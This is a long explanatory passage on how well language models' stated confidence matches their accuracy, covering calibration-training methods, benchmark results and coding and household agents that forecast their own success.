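RLCR improved all three confidence measures compared with correctness-only training, on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, with little change in accuracy. This is good evidence that some of the gain transfers. The reward mattered more than the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on the other datasets was still only 0.26, compared with 0.39 for a correctness-only model that they prompted to write one.

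But RLCR's ECE was seven times as high on the other datasets as on HotpotQA, and the average hides large differences between them. The last column shows b(1 − b), the Brier score from giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy on that dataset:

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE before training | ECE after RLCR | Brier after RLCR | b(1 − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
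| GPQA (science) | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

RLCR clearly beat the constant confidence only on TriviaQA. The comparison is demanding, because finding b for a new dataset requires grading some answers. Still, it shows how much of the error was in the overall level of confidence.

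The errors also ran in opposite directions. The model was mostly overconfident on SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 12%, and mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA, where it was 91%, because accuracy that extreme leaves little room for error in the other direction. If nearly all the gaps on each dataset ran the same way, mean confidence rose only from about 0.46 on SimpleQA to about 0.61 on CommonsenseQA. The model's confidence seems to have stayed too close to a level that suited its training questions. The correctness-only model had a lower ECE on CommonsenseQA, 0.09, but Damani and colleagues point out that it reported high confidence everywhere and this dataset happened to be easy.

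After training on maths, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.25 on five non-maths datasets, compared with 0.49 for the model trained only for correctness, and its accuracy was slightly lower (50.9% against 52.5%). A version first trained on 500 written analyses of uncertainty had an even better ECE of 0.18, but its accuracy fell to 43.8% because it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt to warn against this raised accuracy to 49.8% but also raised ECE to 0.21, so part of the apparent calibration advantage had come with the answering fault.

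### One confidence before reasoning and one after

RLCR trains a single number, which the model gives after its answer. Finlay and colleagues, at the research lab of the AI company Cohere, trained two. Their CALIBER method has the model report a confidence q₁ before it reasons and a confidence q₂ after it answers. For each maths problem, they sampled 32 responses and calculated the fraction that were right, r. Apart from a point for correct formatting, each response earned

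c + [1 − (q₁ − r)²] + [1 − (q₂ − c)²].

So q₁ learns from the success rate of the whole group, and q₂ from the correctness of one answer.

When both were trained at once, the values of q₁ collapsed to a handful early on and never recovered. All 32 responses share the same r, so if the model writes nearly the same q₁ each time, the first bracket hardly varies and provides little training signal. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained q₁ alone for the first 400 of 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model, and for the first 100 of 500 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

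On 1,000 held-out maths problems, the 7B model had an ECE of 0.028, against 0.059 for the best method with a single confidence. The researchers report this as a 52.5% reduction, which is about 0.03 in absolute terms. The other measures changed much less. The Brier score was 0.130, against 0.136 for the best alternative, and AUROC was 0.806 against 0.793. Accuracy was 78.0%, about a point below correctness-only training. The researchers also used these 1,000 problems to choose which stage of each training run to report, which probably makes every method's results look slightly better than they should.

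At 30B, CALIBER had an ECE of 0.022, and the next-best method had 0.023. The next-best method's AUROC was 0.508, so it was giving nearly every problem the same confidence.

The researchers then tested the maths-trained models on science and factual questions, which differ from the training problems in both subject and format. The table compares accuracy with the mean of q₂, calculated from the averages that the paper gives for right and wrong answers:

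| Model and test | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, maths | 0.77 | 0.78 | −0.01 | 0.028 |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.43 | 0.38 | +0.05 | 0.093 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.63 | +0.08 | 0.082 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.35 | 0.05 | +0.30 | 0.296 |
| 30B, maths | 0.83 | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.022 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.59 | 0.58 | +0.01 | 0.025 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.68 | 0.57 | +0.11 | 0.111 |
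| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.45 | 0.05 | +0.40 | 0.399 |

Much of the improvement transferred. Before calibration training, the 7B model's ECE was 0.42 on GPQA, 0.28 on TriviaQA and 0.72 on SimpleQA. But on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, the difference between mean confidence and accuracy that remains after training is about as large as the ECE, so practically all of the remaining calibration error is overconfidence, with the points on the plot below y = x. The 30B result on GPQA looks excellent, but the test has only 198 questions, so the choice of questions alone could shift accuracy by about 0.03.

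ECE and AUROC didn't always improve together. On GPQA, the 7B model's ECE fell by more than three-quarters after calibration training because its confidence dropped to a more suitable level. But it became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.584 before training and 0.585 after. The 30B model's AUROC on GPQA rose from 0.626 to 0.731.

All these scores use q₂. In the 30B model, the confidence before reasoning, q₁, transferred far worse. It averaged about 0.89 on GPQA, 0.89 on TriviaQA and 0.88 on SimpleQA. The model answered 5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so q₁ was too high by more than 0.8 on average there. Users would get almost no help from q₁ in deciding whether to give this model a question.

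Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two training targets, so that q₁ learned from single answers and q₂ from the group's success rate. For the 7B model, the swapped version had a slightly lower ECE on maths (0.024 against 0.028) but a higher ECE on all three unfamiliar datasets, including 0.529 against 0.296 on SimpleQA. Here too, the version that scored better on familiar problems transferred less well. The original targets also did better on new datasets for the 30B model, though the swapped version seems to have had a longer first stage of training, which may explain part of the difference.

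### A model learns only from the numbers it tries

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, identify a reason why calibration rewards can work less well than expected. They sampled responses from three open models before any calibration training, and fewer than 5% had a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning rewards only the responses a model produces, so a model that almost never writes 0.3 is rarely trained towards it, even on questions where 0.3 would have received a higher reward.

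For a simplified model that picks one of several confidence values, the training signal for value i is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J),

where πᵢ is the probability of picking that value, uᵢ is its average reward, and J is the average reward over all values. The rewards differ by at most 1, so the signal can't be larger than πᵢ. If the model picks 0.3 once in 1,000 responses, the signal for 0.3 is at most 0.001, even if 0.3 is exactly right.

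When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on maths, its ECE fell during training but its AUROC didn't rise. The model mostly moved its responses among a few dominant confidence values. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 10% lower.

Models trained on maths with five such methods had an ECE of 0.24 to 0.48 on eight datasets of general, mostly factual questions. The untrained model's ECE was 0.47, so the worst of the five methods did not improve ECE. On maths itself, the five ranged from 0.12 to 0.28.

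To fix this, they add a supervised stage before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and that response's correctness (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 are correct, the correct ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. They then select equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that training covers the whole range of confidence. The model learns confidence from all the responses, but reasoning only from the correct ones.

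With this preparation, all five methods had an ECE between 0.17 and 0.19 on the general questions. Their Brier scores and AUROC also improved, and average accuracy rose by about 1.5 percentage points. On the same questions, the supervised stage alone lowered ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 and the Brier score from 0.45 to 0.29, but AUROC worsened from 0.66 to 0.61. Even with the best combination, confidence still differed from accuracy by 0.17 on average, so preparing the model improves transfer but doesn't make its confidence accurate on new subjects.

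### A preregistered failure

Supervised training can also fail when the training data has too few low confidence targets. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered an experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence target for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. (Despite the title, the target reflects how often the answers were correct, not how often they agreed.) To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli planned to keep only the questions where its most common answer was right.

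That filter removed nearly every example of low confidence. After training, the model still gave almost every answer a very high confidence. AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, the project should have stopped there.

Cacioli then tried again without the filter and labeled the result exploratory. AUROC rose to 0.774, although accuracy still fell to 49.7%. A control model trained on shuffled targets had an AUROC of 0.501, so the gain depended on matching the targets to the right questions. The model had learned to use just two numbers:

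| Stated confidence | Answers | Fraction correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |

Cacioli doesn't report ECE or Brier scores, but these figures imply an ECE of about 0.18 and a Brier score of about 0.21. Both points are far from the diagonal on a calibration plot. Replacing a stated confidence of 5% with 22%, and 95% with 77%, would remove most of the calibration error on this kind of trivia.

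On the MMLU exam questions, which were not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy appeared to rise from 54% to 77%, but the answer format had also changed, and Cacioli needed a different program to read the answers. The control model's replies were readable for only 66 of 498 questions, so they can't be used to determine what caused the apparent rise. This test supports at most a small transfer of discrimination and provides no evidence about calibration.

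### From trivia to school maths

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, ran a test close to the 2022 experiment, training confidence on trivia and other factual questions and testing it on GSM8K. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and kept its answers fixed while they trained its confidence, so accuracy couldn't shift. One version used the Brier reward:

| Method | ECE on factual questions | AUROC on factual questions | ECE on GSM8K | AUROC on GSM8K |
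|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Untrained, with a prompt to reflect first | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Agreement-based reward | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The Brier reward more than halved ECE on factual questions but slightly raised it on GSM8K. Against the fairer baseline, the untrained model with the same reflective prompt, ECE on GSM8K rose by half. AUROC still improved. Results were similar for the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA, whose ECE on GSM8K barely moved (from 0.22 to 0.20) while its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.74. In both studies, training on factual questions made the model better at telling which GSM8K answers were more likely to be right, but did little or nothing to improve the calibration of its stated probabilities. On the harder MATH-500 problems, however, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.49 to 0.19.

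The agreement-based reward instead trains the model to report a number close to an estimated probability of error. To get this estimate, the researchers sampled several answers to each training question, measured how widely their meanings varied, and used graded examples to fit a formula that converts this spread into a probability. An ECE of 0.03 on an unfamiliar subject is among the lowest in these studies, close to the 0.025 of the 30B CALIBER model on GPQA.

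However, the GSM8K result covers only one model and one new dataset, and the researchers report no Brier score. An AUROC of 0.67 is modest, so part of the success could come from an average confidence that happened to be close to the model's accuracy on GSM8K. As described earlier, a target based on agreement also misses errors the model repeats every time.

### Agents that predict their own failure

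An *agent* is a model that takes a series of actions to complete a task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained an agent to report, at each step, the probability that its whole attempt would succeed. The agent was based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and worked in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. It attempted each training task six times and received a Brier reward (or a variant of it) for its confidence at every step, based on whether that attempt eventually succeeded.

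Across four versions of the reward, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. The agent still completed about 20% of its tasks. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts take more steps, so an agent that always reported a confidence of 0.057 would have a Brier score of 0.054. Hathidara therefore attributes much of the improvement to the agent learning the base rate.

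AUROC is also hard to interpret here. A step in a successful attempt might get higher confidence because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because of how far into the attempt it comes. A formula that ignores the agent and simply gives earlier steps higher scores had an AUROC of 0.82 over all steps, better than the trained agents' confidence. Hathidara therefore calculated AUROC in several ways, mostly using only the first three steps, where that formula is no better than chance:

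| Comparison | What it measures | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any successful step with any failed one | A mixture of influences | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Average confidence on different tasks | Recognizing which tasks are hard | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | Foresight about this attempt | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| The same, at the same step number (all steps) | Foresight, without the effect of position | 0.63 | 0.61 to 0.69 |

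None of the four versions passed the third comparison, which Hathidara had chosen in advance as the main test. On the same tasks, trained agents were not measurably better than untrained ones at predicting whether an individual attempt would succeed. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures for both agents, so the test could have missed a moderate gain. The clearest change was at the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action. At that step, AUROC over all tasks rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, so the trained agent was better at recognizing tasks it would probably fail. That could help a user decide which tasks to give the agent, but not when to stop a failing attempt.

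The result was somewhat different in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. The AUROC for attempts at the same task rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the agent's success rate also rose, from 15% to 26%, and a control run couldn't show that the calibration reward was responsible. The agent was trained again in TextWorld, although Hathidara describes the result as a transfer to a second environment. Training an agent on household chores and then testing it on adventure games, with no further training, would test whether the confidence itself transfers.

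## How well the stated confidence of recent models matches their accuracy

Stated confidence is the only kind that most people using a released model can easily get. In 2023, how well it matched accuracy already depended heavily on the questions. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 for an answer and a probability, its ECE was 0.02 on TriviaQA, 0.20 on the science questions in SciQ, and 0.35 on TruthfulQA. A developer who had checked only TriviaQA would have missed the larger errors on the other two. Stated confidence still did better than agreement among ten sampled answers, which had ECEs of 0.08, 0.22 and 0.45 on the same three sets.

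### Eleven models on six sets of questions

In a larger study from May 2026, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues found the same dependence in later models. They preregistered their main analyses, then tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and six were chat models. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of answers right.

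The results for the separate question sets, averaged over the models, were:

| Question set | What the model does | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE, reasoning models | ECE, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Answers science questions | 91% | 96% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| SAT-EN | Answers questions about a passage | 82% | 94% | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| BoolQ | Answers true/false questions | 92% | 82% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
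| LSAT-AR | Solves logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 84% | 59% | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| LifeEval | Predicts a person's age at death | 61% | 53% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| HaluEval | Judges answers that the researchers supply | 69% | 52% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

(Weighted by the number of questions, these rows give about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both are lower than the headline figures, but the gap is the same nine points.)

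The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. The HaluEval row has to be read differently, because its 52% is the share of supplied answers that are correct, which does not depend on the model. The prompt also told the model that the answer was its own, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this tends to raise confidence.

The logic puzzles were easy for four models, which solved 95 to 97% of them, and hard for the other seven, which solved 29 to 45% while stating an average confidence between 64 and 90%. No model was near the 59% average accuracy. OpenAI's o3, one of the four high scorers, was underconfident, with 97% accuracy and 82% confidence. These results are rough because the researchers kept only the 86 of 230 questions that every model had answered in a readable form.

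Reasoning models had a lower average ECE on every set, but the difference was tiny on SciQ and large on the logic puzzles. The labels "reasoning" and "chat" are also imprecise. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers class as a chat model, was one of the four models that solved nearly all the puzzles, while the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 solved fewer than half. Sonnet 4 also had the worst result on HaluEval, where its confidence averaged 96% and its accuracy was 52%.

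For three of the chat models, Michael and colleagues could also compare stated confidence with token probabilities. Stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated, as in 2023. The comparison is somewhat biased against token probabilities because the models wrote out their reasoning first. Once a model has written "therefore the answer is C", the token C has a probability close to 1 as the final answer, even if the reasoning was weak.

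### A test with known probabilities

Question sets usually differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so a difference in calibration between two sets could have several causes. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. A typical question gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached, such as 25. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

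Official life tables supply the right probability. For each age i, they give dᵢ, the chance that a person who reaches age i dies at that age. For a person who has reached age a, the chance of surviving to age i is

Sᵢ = (1 − dₐ)(1 − dₐ₊₁) … (1 − dᵢ₋₁),

and the chance that a guess of k is within r years is the sum of Sᵢdᵢ from i = k − r to i = k + r. With invented numbers, suppose 30% of the people who reach 100 die at that age, 40% of those who reach 101, and 50% of those who reach 102. For a person aged 100, a guess of 101 is within one year with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.79.

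When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it only had to be within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

Ten of the eleven models made nearly optimal guesses, with average success probabilities between 53.0 and 54.5% over the whole test, compared with 56.8% for the best possible guesses. They were overconfident on the hardest questions because they didn't lower their confidence enough when the allowed range was narrow, not because they guessed badly. The question stated the range each time.

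Reasoning models adjusted much better:

| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Slope of overconfidence against difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Share of confidences that are multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

For the slope, the researchers define a question's difficulty as 1 minus the success probability of the best guess. If a model's guesses are close to the best, a slope of 0 means its confidence falls exactly as fast as its chance of success. A slope of 1 means its confidence doesn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and an average confidence of 80%, so its confidence averaged about 80% at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.05.

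Memory may account for part of the reasoning models' success, because the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues used another model to check whether responses drew on specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of this in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's, but in almost none of Claude Sonnet 3.7's. Claude Sonnet 3.7 still had an ECE of 0.04 and a slope of 0.18 on LifeEval, so at least one reasoning model did well without obvious recall. Its good calibration didn't extend to the logic puzzles, where its ECE was 0.39.

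### The hard-easy effect

The LifeEval results clearly show the hard-easy effect, which is overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. Psychologists described this effect in people in the 1970s, and Michael and colleagues explain it the same way in models, as confidence changing less with difficulty than accuracy does. From the hardest level of LifeEval to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 points, but confidence rose by only 46.

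A test at one level of difficulty is therefore a bad guide to another. If confidence rises in a straight line between the two extremes, it equals accuracy on questions that the models get right about 66% of the time. A developer who tested the models only on those questions would find that average confidence matches accuracy, but the same models' confidence is 25 points too high on the one-year questions and 11 or 12 points too low on the 20-year questions.

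A correction fitted at one level can also make calibration worse at another. Subtracting 25 points from every stated confidence would fix the average on the one-year questions. On the 20-year questions, it would lower average confidence from 80% to 56%, where the true probability is 92%.

A model can show a hard-easy effect even when it is calibrated on the full mix of questions. A model that made typical guesses on LifeEval and always stated 53% confidence would be calibrated overall, since about 53% of its guesses would be right. But its confidence would be more than 40 points too high on the one-year questions and too low by nearly as much on the 20-year ones. Because its confidence has no discrimination, the model would be miscalibrated on a set of only hard or only easy questions. Part of the measured effect also comes from grouping questions by their true probability instead of by confidence,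 as explained earlier.

Whether a model is likely to be overconfident or underconfident on a new kind of question therefore depends on how hard the questions are for that model. A developer usually can't know this without grading some answers. The effect is only a tendency, since the models were overconfident by ten points on BoolQ even though their accuracy there was 82%.

### Two hundred private questions

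*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 somewhat newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three times each, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. There were 50 questions in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recalling a specific word from a well-known book, and "unknowable" facts such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The main measure is the Brier score.

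Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Guessing among four options with a confidence of 0.25 each time would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse.

A guesser gets only 25% of the questions right, though, and these models got 55 to 83%. A more informative comparison is b(1 − b), the score from a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy:

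| | Accuracy | Brier score | b(1 − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

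Of the two leaders, Claude scores 44% below its constant-confidence score and Gemini 28% below, so more of Gemini's good result comes from answering correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 fails the guessing comparison but passes this one. Flash-Lite fails both by a wide margin. Most of its stated confidences were near 25% or above 80%, and its high-confidence answers were hardly more likely to be right than its low-confidence ones.

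With only 200 questions, small differences between models mean little. If the squared errors on single questions have a standard deviation of about 0.2, the choice of questions gives each Brier score a standard error of 0.2/√200 = 0.014. The variation between runs that ffrench-Constant and colleagues report doesn't include this error. The scores of 0.103, 0.117 and 0.121 at the top of the ranking are too close to order reliably, while 0.103 and 0.367 are clearly different.

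The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. It is a useful check that the questions are answerable, but one person's result can't show that the best models are as well calibrated as people in general.

Refusals also affect the ranking. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer in 19% of cases, and most refusals overall came from the book questions, which models declined for copyright reasons. The scoring rule treats a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. The penalty for that is much smaller than for a confident mistake, so a model can avoid some of its worst errors by refusing.

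The results on the unknowable questions are the strangest. The best models usually stated about 25% confidence, but the researchers report that they were right far more often than that. Without clues to the answers, the models should have been right about a quarter of the time, as the human tester was (28%). Perhaps the answer options contained clues, since one person wrote all the questions and some options are more plausible than others, such as certain colors for a kiosk. The prompt also defined 25 as "guessing randomly", so the models may have been repeating that number whenever a question looked unanswerable. This is still underconfidence, but it may come from this prompt and these 50 questions. It is therefore weak evidence that the models underestimate what they know elsewhere.

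### Calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam

The official leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam gives an RMS calibration error, on a scale from 0 to 100, for most of the models it lists, including some newer than those in the other two tests. Wrong answer keys inflate this error, as described earlier. A more basic problem with the trend over time is that the error can fall a long way just because models answer more questions correctly.

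RMS calibration error is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Adding the error to the accuracy therefore gives the highest mean confidence that the model could have had. The table uses figures that Phan and colleagues and their partners at Scale AI have published since August 2025:

| Leaderboard entry | Listed by | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible mean confidence |
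|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | August 2025 | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | August 2025 | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| Second-highest accuracy | December 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
| Highest accuracy | December 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |

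A model that stated 93% confidence on every question would have a calibration error of about 90 points if its accuracy were 2.7%, and about 38 if its accuracy were 54.8%. The least and most accurate entries, which have those accuracies, have errors of 89 and 39, so the improvement could have happened without any change in confidence. The two Gemini models also fit this pattern, since accuracy rose by 25 points from one to the other and the error fell by 21.

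The entry with an error of 20 has the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose error is 51, so the improvement must come from its stated confidence. But a model that stated 66% on every question would also have an error of about 20. The lower error therefore shows only that the model's overall confidence is closer to its accuracy. The leaderboard has no measure of discrimination, which would show whether the model is less confident in its wrong answers. The newest entry in early December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5, has an accuracy of 46.1% and no listed calibration error.

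High accuracy can lower calibration error even further on HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions that the organizers launched in September 2026, even if a model's stated confidence never varies. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 80.2% of the questions correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. If each stated 93% confidence on every question, their calibration errors would be only 13, 21 and 22 percentage points.

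The very high errors of early models also arise partly because the organizers kept mainly questions that several leading models had failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 100 wrong. If it repeats its mistakes on an exam made of those 100 questions, it will show 90% confidence and 0% accuracy. Later models were not used to select the questions, but they can share some of the same misconceptions. The exam is therefore a good test of confidence on questions that other models got wrong, but it overstates how overconfident a model is on questions that users ask.

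### Coding agents that forecast their own success

Calibration is harder for agents on long tasks, because one confidence estimate has to cover many steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) tested three models on 100 software tasks that required changing about four files on average. One copy of each model did the work, and another estimated the probability of success. The second copy made its estimate before the work began, from the task and the existing code; partway through, from the steps so far; or afterwards, from the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). It could read files but couldn't run tests.

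| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean forecast before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Afterwards, judging the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Afterwards, with an instruction to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Nearly every forecast was far too high. The forecasts made before and after the work had worse (higher) Brier scores than a constant forecast equal to each model's success rate. Even the bug-finding version, which was the best calibrated, scored 0.31 for GPT (0.23 for the constant forecast), 0.51 for Gemini (0.17) and 0.26 for Claude (0.20).

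The models' confidence fell as they worked, which brought it closer to their success rate. But it fell by about the same amount in successful and failed attempts, so the drop did little to indicate which attempts would fail. GPT's ECE dropped from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and third quarters of the work, while its AUROC stayed at 0.53. On tasks where most attempts fail, any general fall in confidence improves ECE. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

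Discrimination between successes and failures also tended to be worse after the work than before it. AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. None of these differences is statistically significant, because 100 tasks with 22 to 35 successes leave wide margins of error. But there is no sign that reading the finished patch helped, which is surprising because the patch is what succeeds or fails.

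### Why finished work can look better than it is

Claude's average forecast was 17% three-quarters of the way through and 61% for the finished patch. Some of the jump may come from differences in the wording of the prompts. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a coherent patch anchors the judgment, so the model's reasoning shifts from what makes the task hard to how plausible the code looks. In one task involving a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the forecast before starting was 45%, and the main risk listed was not knowing the exact name of an internal setting. The forecast after seeing a tidy patch was 82%, but the patch failed.

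An agent usually keeps working on a patch until it finds nothing more to fix, so the mistakes left at the end are disproportionately ones the model doesn't notice. A copy of the same model is likely to miss them too, just as resampling doesn't reveal an error that a model makes every time.

The evidence doesn't support favoritism alone as the explanation. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT's confidence was 23 points higher for its own patches than for Gemini's, but Gemini's confidence was 19 points higher for GPT's patches than for its own. Seeing the patch raised average confidence above the forecast made before starting only for GPT, while Gemini's confidence fell from 99% to 77%.

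Telling the reviewer to find bugs countered the anchoring in some cases. When a patch for a library catalog added a missing field in one place, the ordinary reviewer was 85% confident in it. The bug-finding reviewer saw that other code would still leave the field out of the results, and was only 25% confident. The patch failed. For Claude and Gemini, the instruction lowered confidence more on failed patches than on successful ones, although the difference could be chance. For GPT, it lowered both by about the same amount, which recalibration could also have done.

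All of these tasks were hard for the models, so we would expect overconfidence from the hard-easy effect alone. The study doesn't show that the same agents would be overconfident on routine repairs that they complete nine times in ten.

### Agents that can see the result

Seeing the work helps more when the agent can also observe the results of its actions. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 household tasks in a simulated home in November 2026. The models were newer than the coding agents and included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Before, during and after each task, the agent listed the requirements it expected to meet or had met, and gave the probability that its list was exactly right. In about half of the runs, the simulator interfered at least once, for example by making the agent drop an object.

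Both accuracy and confidence were higher after the task than before it. Calibration improved for all eight models, though only slightly for GPT-6.1 Terra. For example, ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 0.55 to 0.35 for DeepSeek's model. The coding reviewers could only read a patch, while these agents received a new image and a description of the visible objects after every action. That probably explains much of the difference, although the tasks and models also differed. Even so, the household agents' confidence was generally too high at every stage.

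The agents' confidence did somewhat separate correct judgments from incorrect ones. For the judgments after the task, AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.86. It was lowest when the agents judged whether their latest action had made progress, where Gemini 3.8 Flash scored only 0.53. When Yang and colleagues recalibrated those progress judgments, Gemini's ECE fell from 0.204 to 0.0003 because the formula gave all of them almost the same confidence, equal to the average accuracy. Such uniform confidence can't help an operator decide which judgments to check.

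In two mistakes about single steps, the agents seem to have relied on what they had meant to do instead of checking the result. One agent had to eat some bread but picked up an eggplant and ate that. It inferred that it had eaten the bread and reported progress with 96% confidence. In another run, the simulator made the agent drop its bread. The agent took its empty hand as a sign that it had finished eating, with 88% confidence, although the bread was visible on the floor and its hunger hadn't changed.

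These errors then affected the forecast for the whole task. When an agent wrongly reported progress but left its forecast unchanged, its confidence in that forecast rose on average for all eight models, though by less than after real progress. When an agent wrongly reported progress and revised its forecast, it raised its estimate of how much of the task it would complete by 31 points on average, and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27 points.

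## How to test and correct confidence on a new kind of question

Testing confidence on a new kind of question takes six steps:

1. Write down the intended use and the decision that the confidence will control.
2. Fix the model version, the prompt, the tools and the sampling settings.
3. Choose whole topics for the test, and keep them out of anything used to tune the confidence.
4. Sample questions from those topics and grade the model's answers.
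5. Plot the results beside those for familiar questions.
6. If the confidence is off, fit a correction on some topics and test it on others.

Suppose a health charity has a model whose stated confidence is well calibrated on trivia, and wants it to answer medical questions on its website. The site will show an answer if the confidence is 0.9 or higher and pass every other question to a nurse. The charity will accept one wrong answer in every ten shown.

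Once the charity has written this down, it knows what to collect. It needs questions that visitors ask, because exam questions may be easier or harder for the model. It also needs precise results for confidence of 0.9 and above, since the nurse handles everything else.

### Whole topics, not random questions

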